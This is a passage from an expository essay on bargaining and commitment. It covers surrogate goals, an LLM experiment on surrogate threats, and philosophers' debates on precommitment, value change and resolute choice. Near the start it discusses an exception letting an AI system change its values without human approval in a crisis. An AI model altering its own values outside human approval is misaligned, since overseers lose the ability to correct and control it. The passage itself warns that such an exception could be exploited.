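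The Center also worries that developers could rule out surrogate goals by accident. For example, a seemingly sensible rule that an AI system must never change its values without human approval would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal in a crisis when no human was available. The Center suggests an exception for that case. The exception would have to be very narrow, since a system with bad aims could describe almost any change as a surrogate goal.

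Finally, surrogate goals may work for one person but fail for several. If a woman's relatives also want her to live, a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family. If each of them has adopted a different surrogate goal, a threat against one of those goals puts pressure on only one person, so the blackmailer may still prefer to threaten her life. Baumann concludes that the family's surrogate goals would have to overlap in the same way as their original goals, which would be hard to coordinate.

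### An experiment with language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can respond to a surrogate threat as they would to an ordinary one. The surrogate goal was to prevent people from burning money. The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they checked and corrected by hand. In the ordinary version of one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

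They compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training on examples teaches the model to respond to surrogate threats as it responds to ordinary ones.
- **Three steps:** the model first decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model rewrites it as an ordinary threat. It then responds to the rewritten version in a fresh session that contains no trace of the original.
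- **Three steps with trained translation:** the same procedure, with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The researchers tested models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They sampled 20 responses to each threat and compared how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning, which they tried only on GPT-3.5, matched the original behaviour best. The three-step method was almost as good, and simple prompting was much worse. GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting, so the three-step method produced usable results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

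The researchers also used 1,216 other scenarios to test whether the models would start protecting money from fire when nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour by about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Prompting changed it by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned in writing before answering, and by more than 10 when they didn't. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9. Prompting also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on general tests of ability, apparently because the model refused to answer more often. The other methods had little or no effect on such scores.

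So the method with the fewest side effects leaves the model's values unchanged. The model that decides whether to give in receives only an ordinary threat, and the surrounding program makes the whole system act as if it cared about burned money. This is enough for a surrogate goal to work if the threatener can verify how the system will respond.

The experiment didn't include a threatener who could choose between the two threats, so it doesn't show that anyone would switch to the harmless one. The models also had only two options, giving in or refusing. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a real target might respond to a negative advertising campaign with positive advertisements, and that the equivalent response to a threat to burn money is unclear.

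## How precommitment differs from changing values

The owner of the painting could also discourage blackmailers without changing what she cares about. If she put her savings in an account that nobody could open for a year, and blackmailers knew this, they would have nothing to gain by threatening her. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) points out that time locks protect bank vaults in much the same way. He also gives the example of a police officer with numbered tickets that can't be erased. If the officer writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver, it is too late for the driver to make threats.

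These are cases of precommitment, which changes an agent's options but not its values. The owner would still rather lose 24 than lose the painting, but she can't access the money.

### Ways of binding oneself

The best-known case of precommitment is Homer's story of Odysseus, which Jon Elster and other writers have used to discuss the idea. Odysseus longs to hear the Sirens but fears that their singing will lure him into danger, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to resist if he tries to get free. The song may change what he wants for a while, and the ropes stop him from acting on that desire without changing it.

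A milder method leaves the option open but makes it less attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worker who always plans to save for retirement but spends the money on small treats instead. She joins a scheme that pays part of her wages into a fund, with a penalty for withdrawing money and a month's notice for leaving. She likes treats as much as before, but getting the money for them is no longer worth the penalty or the wait.

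Schelling describes a buyer who uses a penalty of this kind to win a negotiation. The buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows this and can hold out for $19,000, since the buyer would still gain $1,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $19,000 would now cost him $24,000, and he would rather go without the house. Any forfeit of at least $4,000 would have the same effect. If the seller can see that the bet is binding, he has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

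The buyer could also have made the house worth less to him. If he likes it because it is near his business, he could move the business, but Schelling notes that he would then be no better off than if he had paid the higher price. Suppose he instead changed his tastes, so that he minded commuting less and really wouldn't pay more than $16,000 for the house. By his original values, he would get a $20,000 house for $16,000, because he would still be spared the commute.

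Schelling also mentions burning one's bridges. An army that has done this can't retreat, so an enemy who sees the smoke has to expect a fight, even if the soldiers are as frightened as before.

An agent can also hand the decision to someone or something else. Kavka lists three possible "retaliation-agents" for a defender whose threats nobody believes: people known to be eager to punish the offence, machines that retaliate automatically, and the defender's own future self, altered to be willing to retaliate. Using other people or machines is precommitment, whereas altering oneself is value change. Kavka thinks a defender may have to resort to value change if the other two options are unavailable.

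Some ways of influencing one's later behaviour are neither precommitment nor a change of values. In a story of Parfit's, which the encyclopedia retells, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, and he says that he loves his children, so the robber should kill them. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber's best move is to leave before the police arrive. The drug keeps the man from acting on what he wants, but it doesn't remove any of his options or stop him loving his children.

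### Who would escape if they could

After precommitment, an agent still chooses what is best by its old utility function U, but it has fewer options or faces penalties for some of them. After value change, an agent has the same options as before but chooses what is best by a new function, V. Both agents may do the same thing, so an observer may be unable to tell them apart until something goes wrong.

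Suppose two countries face N's dilemma. The first still wants as little harm as possible but has set up a machine to retaliate automatically. The second has changed its values so that it now wants to retaliate, and it would launch its missiles itself. An enemy attacks both anyway.

Then the launch equipment jams in both countries. The first government is relieved and leaves it alone, while the second sends for an engineer to repair it. Schelling observes that once a threat has failed, both sides have an interest in undoing the commitment, because the commitment is the only remaining reason to carry out the threat. This is true of the first country and its enemy, but the second country has no such interest because it wants to do what it threatened. MacIntosh makes this point in answering the objection that someone with a new taste for retaliation is as helpless as someone who has delegated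 the decision to a machine. He says that the person with the new taste retaliates willingly and has no reason afterwards to regret becoming a retaliator, because they judge that decision by their new values.

Now suppose the equipment works, but before the launch, news arrives that the government that ordered the attack has fallen to people who had always opposed it. The machine's programmers didn't anticipate this, so it will fire. The first country would stop the machine if it could, for the same reason it would have done so without the news. The second country can take the news into account, but it will judge it by its new values. It may hold its fire if it came to want the guilty punished, but it will launch if it came to want every deterrable attack answered.

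Precommitment is also harder to believe when the agent wants to escape it. In the earlier example, a taste for retaliation cut the chance of an attack from 20% to 2%, and expected deaths from 20 million to 5 million. Suppose the machine does the same. If the first country secretly fits an off switch that it would use if attacked, expected deaths fall to 2 million, because an attack without retaliation would kill 100 million people. If the enemy discovers the switch, expected deaths return to 20 million. The switch is worth fitting if the chance of discovery is below one in six, and an enemy who can calculate this has good reason to suspect that the switch exists.

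Once the second country has changed its values, it has no use for a switch. The enemy still has reason to doubt that the change took place, since the country had a reason to fake it, but doesn't have to worry that the country kept a way out.

Other people can also release an agent from a bond. In the house sale, the seller could offer the person who holds the bet a small sum to cancel it, threatening otherwise to sell for $16,000. At that price the holder wins nothing, so they should take the money, and the buyer would no longer be committed. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that buying them all off would cost too much. The seller couldn't use this tactic on a buyer whose tastes had changed, because there would be no bet to cancel.

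### What the other side rewards

A lender who worries about a borrower's love of money is worried about being repaid. If the borrower offers his house as security, he will lose it by not paying, so his love of money becomes a reason to pay. He gets the loan without caring about money any less.

The same is true of several cases that seemed to call for a change of values. In a prisoner's dilemma, an enforceable fine of more than 1 for defecting would outweigh the player's gain. MacIntosh's collector could leave a deposit that he would lose if he stole any more marbles, and the owner could stop keeping watch. An enemy who cares only about whether missiles will arrive should fear a machine as much as a vengeful government.

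The toxin puzzle is different because the billionaire pays for the intention to drink the toxin, and removing every other option produces the behaviour without the intention. Suppose someone arranges for nurses to strap them down tomorrow afternoon and pour the toxin into their mouth. At midnight they can be certain that they will swallow it, but they don't intend to drink it, so they don't earn the million.

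A penalty would work better, because someone who will lose everything they own by not drinking has a reason to drink and can intend to drink for that reason. The philosopher Mele, in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, considers a contract to give one's most prized possessions to one's worst enemy if one doesn't drink, and thinks a person who had signed it would perhaps have the intention. Kavka's rules forbid such contracts, which is why the puzzle remains. Kavka allows that a promise to oneself could help someone who takes pride in never releasing themselves from such promises, but that person already has the unusual value the method needs.

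Even agreeing to a penalty does not earn someone a reward for wanting something for its own sake. If the billionaire paid only people who wanted to drink the toxin for no further reason, someone with a contract would not qualify, because they would want to drink only to keep their possessions. Similarly, a man who has promised to forfeit $5,000 if he stops visiting a friend will probably keep visiting, but the penalty does not make him like the friend's company.

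| What the other side rewards | Example | Removing other options | Penalising them | Changing values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **An act** | Repaying a loan | Can work | Can work | Can work |
| **An intention** | The toxin puzzle | Fails | Could work, but the rules forbid it | Works if the person can do it in time |
| **Wanting something for its own sake** | Friendship | Fails | Fails | Can work |

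In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box only if it expects the agent to one-box, so an agent that could bind itself to one-boxing before the prediction would not need to change its values.

### Comparing the costs

| | Precommitment | Changing values |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversing it** | The agent can set an end date | The changed agent will usually want to stay changed |
| **Proving it** | The agent can show a contract or device, but has to rule out hidden exits | The agent has to show its motives |
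| **Other decisions** | Usually only the options it names | Similar choices may change too |
| **If circumstances change** | The old terms apply, even if they no longer make sense | The agent can adapt, but by its new values |

Odysseus's crew can untie him once the ship is out of earshot. If he had instead made himself dislike music, he would have been safe from the Sirens, but he would not have enjoyed any songs on the way home. He also would not have wanted to change back, for the same reasons that agents generally preserve their goals. The advantage of changing his taste is that he would not have needed a crew to restrain him.

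Binding yourself is most likely to do harm when the other side has done the same, as with the two AI systems that each locked in a demand for 60%. In Schelling's version, a buyer and a seller bargain by post, and each is bound by his own offer as soon as he signs it. If the buyer signs for $16,000 and the seller for $19,000, there is no sale. Suppose the buyer expects to pay $18,000 if he doesn't bind himself, for a gain of $2,000. If he binds himself, he gains $4,000 if the seller gives in and nothing if the seller can't or won't, so binding himself is worthwhile only if the seller is more likely than not to give in. A buyer who had changed his tastes would run the same risk of losing the house, and by his original values the loss would be just as large.

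If both methods would satisfy the other side, precommitment usually seems better. It affects fewer of the agent's other choices, and the agent can normally arrange it faster than it could acquire a new desire. A borrower who can offer collateral, for example, has no good reason to spend years learning not to care about money. But precommitment can be expensive, and often nobody can enforce it. Schelling calls it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves.

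Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but no court will enforce the promise, and once free he will have every reason to break it. Schelling suggests that the prisoner might confess a secret the kidnapper could use to blackmail him or, if he has none, do something shameful in front of the kidnapper. A prisoner who came to want the kidnapper to go unpunished would not need to do either, provided he could convince the kidnapper that he wanted this.

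Precommitment also requires that someone be able to observe the act. An employer can't fine a worker for thefts that nobody detects, and a school can't easily check whether a teacher keeps political opinions out of the classroom. Schelling says people then have to attach penalties to something they can measure, as when an employer punishes all the staff for missing stock. A worker who has come to dislike stealing will leave the stock alone even when nobody is counting it. The employer can't see that dislike directly either, but only has to judge the worker's character once instead of watching every shift.

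### When nobody else responds

Odysseus binds himself because he expects the song to distort his values, and the house buyer does so to influence the seller. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) describe a person who needs to bind herself even though her values stay the same and nobody reacts to them.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, fast enough that she gets through them all in a short time. She may eat as many as she likes, but if she eats infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version (*Binding and Its Consequences*, 2010), the first piece is half the apple and worth 1/2 to her, the second is a quarter and worth 1/4, and so on, while leaving the Garden is worth −10.

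Suppose Eve is sure that her choice about one piece won't influence her later choices. Taking the first piece gains her 1/2, whatever she does about the others, because one piece can't change whether she eats finitely or infinitely many. If she reasons this way about every piece, she eats the whole apple and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing everything. If she could bind herself at the start to take only the first ten pieces, she would get 1 − 1/1024, or about 0.999.

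Eve could also protect herself by changing her values. If she came to dislike apple after the tenth piece, she would refuse the rest and get the same 0.999 by her original values. This exception to the argument for goal preservation is unusual because she gains without anyone responding to the change. The proof behind that argument compared the best act by U with the best act by V in a single choice. Eve's choices together lead to disaster, even though each is the best one by U given what she does about the other pieces.

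Whichever method she uses has to be extremely reliable, because even a tiny independent chance of a lapse at each piece would ruin her, a point Arntzenius and colleagues credit to the philosopher Jamie Dreier. Even if the chance were one in ten million, she would be certain to accept infinitely many pieces over infinitely many offers.

Arntzenius and colleagues don't think Eve is irrational if she can't bind herself. They think she lacks a useful ability, and that people who lack it do worse in some situations. They compare her to infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and considers only her interests. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking piece 37. The other advisers should do the same for their pieces, so Eve has to leave the Garden even though none of them has made a mistake.

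### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Meacham considers whether Eve lacks an option, such as a button that fixes all her later choices, or the willpower to always carry out her plans. He argues that only the extra option would help someone who follows standard decision theory. Such a person takes each piece when it is offered because the theory recommends it, so she could never carry out a plan to refuse one, however strong her will. Other philosophers reply that a rational person can stick to a plan for its own sake, which amounts to rejecting the standard theory.

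Meacham also rejects Arntzenius and colleagues' defense of the theory. They treat a bad result as no objection to a theory of choice if it arises only for people who can't bind themselves. But an Eve with a button that binds her is in a different situation from an Eve without one, so a good result in the first situation doesn't excuse a bad result in the second. The defense would be fair if no theory could help Eve avoid the bad result without a button, but Meacham thinks some can.

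He constructs one, which he calls cohesive decision theory. It considers complete strategies, which specify what to do in every situation the agent might face, and scores each by the agent's original beliefs and values:

score of a strategy = sum, over all outcomes, of (original probability of the outcome if the agent follows the strategy) × (original utility of the outcome)

The agent should then do whatever the best strategy prescribes for its present situation. This is what it would have bound itself to do, even though it never made that commitment. If there is no best strategy, as in Eve's case, one that is close enough will do. Eve may stop after the first hundred pieces, since that scores almost 1 and taking them all scores −9.

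This seems a sensible way out of the apple problem, but imagining a commitment isn't always a good substitute for making one. Meacham mentions an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar but thinks she will probably drink if she goes. Suppose an evening there without drinking is worth 10 to her, an evening at home 5, and an evening of drinking −50, and that she is 80% likely to give in. Going is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 50 = −38. But the strategy of going and not drinking is worth 10, so under the cohesive theory she should go. That would be good advice if a friend had agreed to take her home the moment she ordered a drink, but without that arrangement she would do much better to stay home.

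The theory must also specify whether to use an agent's original values or her current ones after her values change. Meacham describes someone who now cares only about the happiness of sentient beings but expects to care only about money later. If her strategies are scored by her original values, she should keep promoting happiness even after she stops caring about it. Meacham also gives a second version of the theory, which uses her values at the time she acts. Under that version, she should collect money once she cares only about money.

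The first version would make MacIntosh's remedy for the deterrence dilemma pointless. N originally wants to minimise harm, and if the enemy can tell which strategy N follows, a strategy of retaliating may serve that aim best. N should then retaliate after an attack because it would have bound itself to do so, and coming to value retaliation would add nothing. But N would be killing millions of people while still wanting, above all, to avoid harm. MacIntosh thinks no rational agent could do this, and his case for changing one's values depends on that claim.

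## Keeping one's values and acting on a disposition or resolve

David Gauthier, whose work MacIntosh was answering, thinks a rational agent can keep its values, remain free to act on them, and still have good reason to honour a commitment that goes against what it most wants at the time.

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) explains why with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better by harvesting together, and she will help him if she expects him to help her in return. But he is about to retire to Florida, where nobody will know his reputation, and he doesn't care about her. Once she has helped him, helping her would take work and gain him nothing.

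Suppose he gets 4 if she helps and he doesn't, 3 if both help, and 2 if each harvests alone. If he always does what is best for him at the time, he will leave for Florida once his crops are in. She can see this, so she doesn't help, and he gets 2. He could get 3 by sincerely assuring her that he would return the help. But he is a poor liar, and he can't sincerely promise what he expects to have decisive reason not to do. Gauthier concludes that the farmer is wrong about his reasons, and that if judging each act by its own consequences leaves him with 2, he should judge his acts in some other way.

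### Constrained maximisation

Gauthier's first proposal, from the 1980s, compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always chooses the act with the highest expected utility. A constrained maximiser is willing to cooperate for mutual benefit even when she would gain more by defecting. As *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff, 1993) explains, a constrained maximiser estimates how likely the others are to cooperate, and cooperates only if she then expects to do better than she would if nobody cooperated.

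In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, let x be the chance that the other player cooperates. A constrained maximiser cooperates if

3x + 1(1 − x) > 2

which means that x must be above 1/2. A straightforward maximiser defects whatever x is.

If people can read each other's characters well enough, constrained maximisers will cooperate with one another and get 3, while straightforward maximisers get 2. A player therefore has good reason, by her own values, to become a constrained maximiser. Gauthier adds that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition it was rational to adopt. So she acts rationally when she cooperates, even though she would still prefer the 4 she could get by defecting.

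In 1984 Gauthier applied the same principle to deterrence. N's readiness to retaliate is rational if it reduces expected deaths. By his principle, it is then also rational for N to retaliate if the enemy attacks anyway, even though retaliating would kill another 150 million people in the earlier example.

### Why Gauthier changed his mind about threats

By 1994 Gauthier no longer accepted that N should retaliate. Making the threat may have been a reasonable gamble, but the attack shows that the gamble has failed, and N would be ignoring this if it retaliated. The farmer has no such evidence of failure when his neighbour helps him, because his assurance has achieved what he wanted.

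In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier therefore proposes a new test. When the time comes to carry out a commitment, the agent compares how well its life will go if it does so with how well it would have expected its life to go if it had made no commitment. If the first is at least as good, the agent should carry out the commitment. Otherwise the commitment has proved foolish, and the agent should do whatever is now best.

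| Commitment | Result of carrying it out | Result of never committing | Carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Returning the neighbour's help** | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| **Drinking the toxin, if a day's illness is as bad as losing $1,000** | $999,000 | $0 | Yes |
| **Paying $100 for something worth $120 to the buyer, when the seller would have taken $50** | $20 | $0 | Yes |
| **Keeping a minor appointment that clashes with a vital interview** | Missing the interview | Attending it | No |
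| **Retaliating after a nuclear attack** | 250 million deaths | At most 100 million deaths | No |

Gauthier argues that the buyer has to pay even though he could have offered less, because nobody would trade with a person who felt free to withhold payment whenever he decided he had offered too much.

Gauthier thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink" the toxin. He points out that people would spend a night tied to a couch, with a tube ready to deliver the toxin in the morning, if the billionaire accepted this as proof of intention. Deciding to drink is a more comfortable way to earn the same money. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, replies that a rational intention doesn't make the drinking rational.

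The new test also rules out some useful promises. In another of Gauthier's examples, a farmer gets 5 by harvesting alone. Exchanging help with his neighbour has an 80% chance of bringing him 8 and a 20% chance of bringing him 0, and he will find out which only after she has helped him. The exchange is worth 6.4 to him on average, so he would like to promise. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise will leave him with 0, less than the 5 he could have had by not making it, so under the test he should break it. His neighbour gets 9 if they work separately, 10 if he returns her help, and 0 if he doesn't. A promise he will keep only 80% of the time is worth 8 to her on average, so she turns him down.

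Gauthier's solution is to apply the test to policies. If the farmer expects ten such exchanges, a policy of keeping every promise will bring him about 64, compared with 50 if he works alone. He can keep an unlucky promise and still be better off than if he had never had the policy. Similarly, a firm can have reason to retaliate at a loss against a competitor's price cut if its policy of retaliating is profitable overall.

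But no policy could make up for the harm of carrying out what Gauthier calls an "apocalyptic" threat, one that would bring disaster on the person who made it. He concludes that a rational agent can't sincerely make such a threat, and accepts that this may sometimes leave the agent unable to save itself.

### Whether the disposition would last

MacIntosh argues that Gauthier's approach fails even in the easy cases. Before the neighbour decides, the farmer's disposition to return help is useful because it persuades her to help him. Once she has helped, its only effect is to give him 3 instead of 4. If a disposition is rational because having it serves his aims, the rational disposition at that point is to defect, and by Gauthier's own principle he should act on it.

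If the farmer can change his disposition, he will change it as soon as his crops are in. His neighbour can foresee this, so she won't help. If he can't change it, she will help him and he will help her in return, but MacIntosh thinks the disposition then merely forces him to do so. MacIntosh later compared being locked into a course of action to wearing a mechanical suit that can't be taken off and that pushes the wearer's finger onto the button. Putting the suit on may have been rational, but the wearer isn't choosing to press the button.

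Gauthier might say that the earlier disposition takes priority because it was the best one overall, or because the farmer needed it to get his neighbour's help. MacIntosh replies that both reasons also support a new disposition after she has helped. "Best overall" then means best from that point on, and the farmer now has to be willing to defect to get the 4. At most, he has two conflicting commitments, each of which was rational when he made it. MacIntosh allows that cooperating might be a free and rational choice if the only disposition that counted were the one adopted before the neighbour's decision, but Gauthier's principle doesn't single out that moment.

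Gauthier's best reply, in a letter to MacIntosh, was that an agent whose commitments lapsed would not have the most advantageous way of deliberating, because others would know its commitments were empty. A farmer who would reconsider after getting help gets 2, while one who wouldn't gets 3. MacIntosh agrees that the second way of deliberating is better to have, but he doubts that the farmer can have it while keeping his old aims, because those aims will give him a reason to reconsider.

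The reply does show that if the farmer could choose once, at the start, between complete ways of deliberating, he should choose one that doesn't lapse. Meacham's cohesive theory similarly judges whole strategies by the agent's original beliefs and values. But the reply only shows which way of deliberating is most beneficial to have. To show that the farmer has good reason to help once his own crops are in, Gauthier must also assume that the most beneficial way of deliberating is the correct one.

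### Rational irrationality

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit rejects that assumption. He argues that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally, but that the resulting acts are still irrational.

In Parfit's main example, two people on a desert island can read each other's characters. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The second man can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier's original principle implies that it is rational to refuse, because the disposition to ignore threats was worth acquiring. Parfit disagrees, because he thinks it is irrational to die for a coconut.

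Gauthier at first accepted that refusing was rational. He later added the condition that the agent must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made its life go better. This seems to let the man hand over the coconut, but Parfit changes the story. In the new version, ignoring threats once saved the man's life, so the disposition has been good for him on the whole. A rescue party has also just landed, so giving in wouldn't lead to slavery. The revised principle still implies that he should refuse and be blown up.

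Gauthier could instead say that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it is beneficial. The man could then rationally hand over the coconut. But the farmer could also rationally leave for Florida without helping, because his disposition stopped being beneficial once his crops were in. Parfit has reached this problem through a different argument.

Parfit also denies that people need Gauthier's principle in order to acquire useful dispositions. Someone who thinks they should always do what is best for them can agree that they should become a threat-ignorer, because becoming one is itself an act with good consequences. Even if believing Gauthier's principle benefited people, that wouldn't make the principle true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that they could act rationally only if they were called Bertie and wore a pink bow tie, the belief would be useful but false.

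Gauthier answers that acts differ from beliefs. Whether a belief is true doesn't depend on how anyone reasons, but he sees no comparable standard for judging individual acts. He asks why we should call a way of deliberating rational if another would serve the agent's aims better. This is a fair challenge in the harvest case, where keeping the commitment leaves the farmer better off than never making it. It is much less persuasive in the island case, where the man can see that refusing will kill him and achieve nothing.

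### Whether a change of values escapes Parfit's objection

Parfit's objection is strongest when someone acts against their own aims. He returns to the father who took a drug to make himself immune to a robber's threats. Suppose the robber saw him take it and knows what it does, so nothing the father does afterwards affects the robber. While drugged, the father burns his manuscripts *because* he wants to preserve them. Gauthier's principle implies that this act is rational, since it results from a useful state of mind. Parfit finds that very hard to believe.

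If the drug had instead made the father want his manuscripts destroyed, burning them would have been a sensible way to get what he wanted. If the man on the island had come to prefer death to giving in, refusing would be the option he liked best. Changing one's values therefore avoids the charge that the later act is irrational by the aims the agent has when acting.

Changing one's values doesn't avoid every version of the objection. Parfit mostly discusses what is good for the agent, and being blown up just before a rescue seems bad for the man even if he has come to prefer it. The new values also remove a safeguard. A man who still wanted above all to live might overcome his disposition when he saw the rescue party, but a man who preferred death to giving in would not want to overcome it. An exception for disastrous threats would have been as easy to exploit as N's exemption for undeterrable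 attackers.

### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen thinks a person can stick to a plan simply because she adopted it. He contrasts two kinds of chooser. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will prefer later and picks the best plan she will then be willing to carry out. A resolute chooser picks the best plan available and carries it out, even if a new calculation would favour abandoning it.

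McClennen (1990), in *The feasibility of resolute choice*, argues that sophisticated choosers sometimes pay to be held to plans that resolute choosers carry out unaided. Suppose someone offers to hold the farmer to his promise for a fee of 0.2. If the farmer is sophisticated, he accepts and ends up with 2.8, which is better than the 2 he would get without his neighbour's help. If he is resolute and his neighbour knows it, he does the same work without paying the fee and gets 3.

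Resolve can also help when nobody responds to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 that passes an electric current through his body. Each week he can move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to take the next step. But the highest settings are so painful that he would rather have stayed at 0 with no money. Because his preferences form a cycle, no utility function can represent them.

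If he knows he will always take the next step, his best option is to refuse the first one and get nothing. But suppose setting 20 is still comfortable and he can resolve to stop there. He then gets $200,000 and avoids the pain, as long as he keeps to his plan when setting 21 looks slightly better.

In the toxin puzzle, the best available plan is to intend to drink the toxin and then drink it, which is worth $999,000. A resolute chooser therefore forms the intention, and the next afternoon she drinks the toxin because that was her plan, even though she still doesn't like the idea.

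### Bratman on plans and regret

In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Michael Bratman (1999) agrees that intentions should have some stability, but he doesn't think one should drink the toxin. He starts from the fact that people often settle on partial plans and fill in the details later. Two friends may agree to meet on Saturday before they have chosen a restaurant. Such plans help people organise their lives and coordinate with others, and they would be of little use if everyone kept reconsidering them.

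Bratman rejects both sophistication and a strong form of resolution. Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman thinks sophistication can't account for cases where people should stick to a plan despite what they now prefer, while strong resolution leaves them unable to respond to a new evaluation of their options. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare compare the strongly resolute person to a machine locked into its plan.

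His alternative is a no-regret condition. Someone should stick to a plan against their present preference if, at its end, they would be glad to have kept to it and would regret having abandoned it. The worker who wants to spend her retirement savings on small treats meets this condition, since she will be glad later if she saves and sorry if she doesn't. So does the self-torturer, if abandoning his plan at setting 20 would lead him all the way to the painful settings.

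The toxin drinker doesn't meet this condition. By the next evening, someone who drank the toxin would be ill and no richer than if they had poured it away, so drinking it isn't rational. Bratman also accepts that people can rationally intend only what they expect will be rational to do, so someone who understands this can't rationally form the intention to drink and doesn't get the million. The farmer seems to be in the same position. If he doesn't care about his neighbour, he won't regret leaving for Florida without helping her.

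The no-regret condition explains why resolve seems sensible against temptation, where people are later glad they kept to the plan, but strange in the toxin puzzle. Kavka mentioned people who take pride in keeping promises to themselves. They could meet the condition because they would be glad to have drunk the toxin.

*Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions* (2021) defends standard rational choice theory against the charge that it is self-defeating. The paper considers both ideal agents, who can form and revise intentions instantly, and real people, who have only limited control over theirs. This difference could matter in the toxin puzzle. An ideal agent would have no reason to keep the intention to drink the toxin after midnight. A person who was slow to change their mind might still have that intention the next afternoon and drink the toxin, and might get the million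 for that reason.

### MacIntosh's later assessment of Gauthier

MacIntosh (2013) argues in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* that the lapsing objection also defeats Gauthier's 1994 test. After the neighbour has helped, the farmer can form a new intention to leave without helping her. He will be better off carrying out this intention than if he had never formed it, so it passes the test too.

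MacIntosh also questions why assurances and failed threats should be treated differently. When the farmer returns the help, he knows that he is better off than if he had never promised, whereas N, if it retaliated, would not be better off for having made the threat. But both would knowingly be giving up a better result, and MacIntosh thinks the difference is only one of degree. By declining to make the threat, N accepts 20 million expected deaths instead of 5 million to be sure that it will never have to retaliate. MacIntosh suggests that this amounts to avoiding the worst possible outcome instead of maximising expected utility.

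MacIntosh's most ambitious charge is that Gauthier's 1994 theory contradicts itself. Suppose N's leaders could have themselves brainwashed into intending to retaliate. The theory seems to recommend the brainwashing, because it would reduce expected harm. But the theory also counts the resulting intention as irrational, and MacIntosh infers that it forbids any act that would produce that intention.

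This is less convincing than the lapsing objection. One can call an intention irrational and still allow some acts that would cause someone to have it, as Parfit does in the case of the drugged father. If the brainwashing changed what the leaders wanted, retaliation would serve their new aims, so Gauthier could count the new intention as rational too.

MacIntosh uses the same argument to conclude that no aim, even a moral one, is always rational to keep, because there could be a situation in which the best way to serve it is to adopt another. He thinks moral education already works like this. Young children are selfish, can't hide what they want, and depend on adults who won't fully trust them until they care about fairness for its own sake. They therefore have selfish reasons to acquire moral aims, and as adults they might have moral reasons to give those aims up. His conclusion about all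 aims relies on the doubtful charge of contradiction, which isn't needed for the more modest claim that people sometimes have reason to replace an aim in order to serve it.

### Four ways to keep a commitment

The farmer could help his neighbour because he had put down a deposit, was a constrained maximiser, had resolved to help, or had come to want to repay her.

| | What changes | What makes the later act rational | Could the agent do otherwise? | Would it regret the act? |
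|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Precommitment** | The available options, or their costs | With a penalty, the act is now the best option. If no other option is left, there is no later choice to judge | Not if the other options are gone. With a penalty, yes, but at a price | It may wish it could have escaped |
| **Disposition** | How the agent decides | For Gauthier, the act comes from a way of deciding that it paid to adopt. Parfit and MacIntosh deny that this is enough | Gauthier thinks so. MacIntosh thinks the disposition will lapse unless it forces the act | It still prefers what defecting would have brought, but under the 1994 test it is no worse off than if it had never committed itself |
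| **Resolve** | The agent adopts a plan | For McClennen, the act belongs to the best plan. For Bratman, the agent must also expect to be glad it kept to the plan | Yes | A resolute toxin drinker might. Under Bratman's condition, the agent expects not to |
| **Value change** | What the agent wants | The act is the best one by its new values | Yes, but it doesn't want to | Not by its new values, though its old values may count the act as a loss |

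## One-boxing in Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent has a good chance of getting the $1 million only if it is disposed to leave the $1,000 behind. It can come to do this in at least four ways, only one of which involves a change in what it wants.

### Four routes to one box

MacIntosh proposes that the agent come to prefer leaving the extra $1,000. Suppose it comes to dislike taking the $1,000 in this situation as much as it likes getting $1,500. It then considers taking both boxes $500 worse than taking only the second, whether the second box is full or empty. This changes its utility function only slightly.

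An agent could instead be bound in advance, for instance by a lock it can't open on the $1,000 box, and still want the $1,000.

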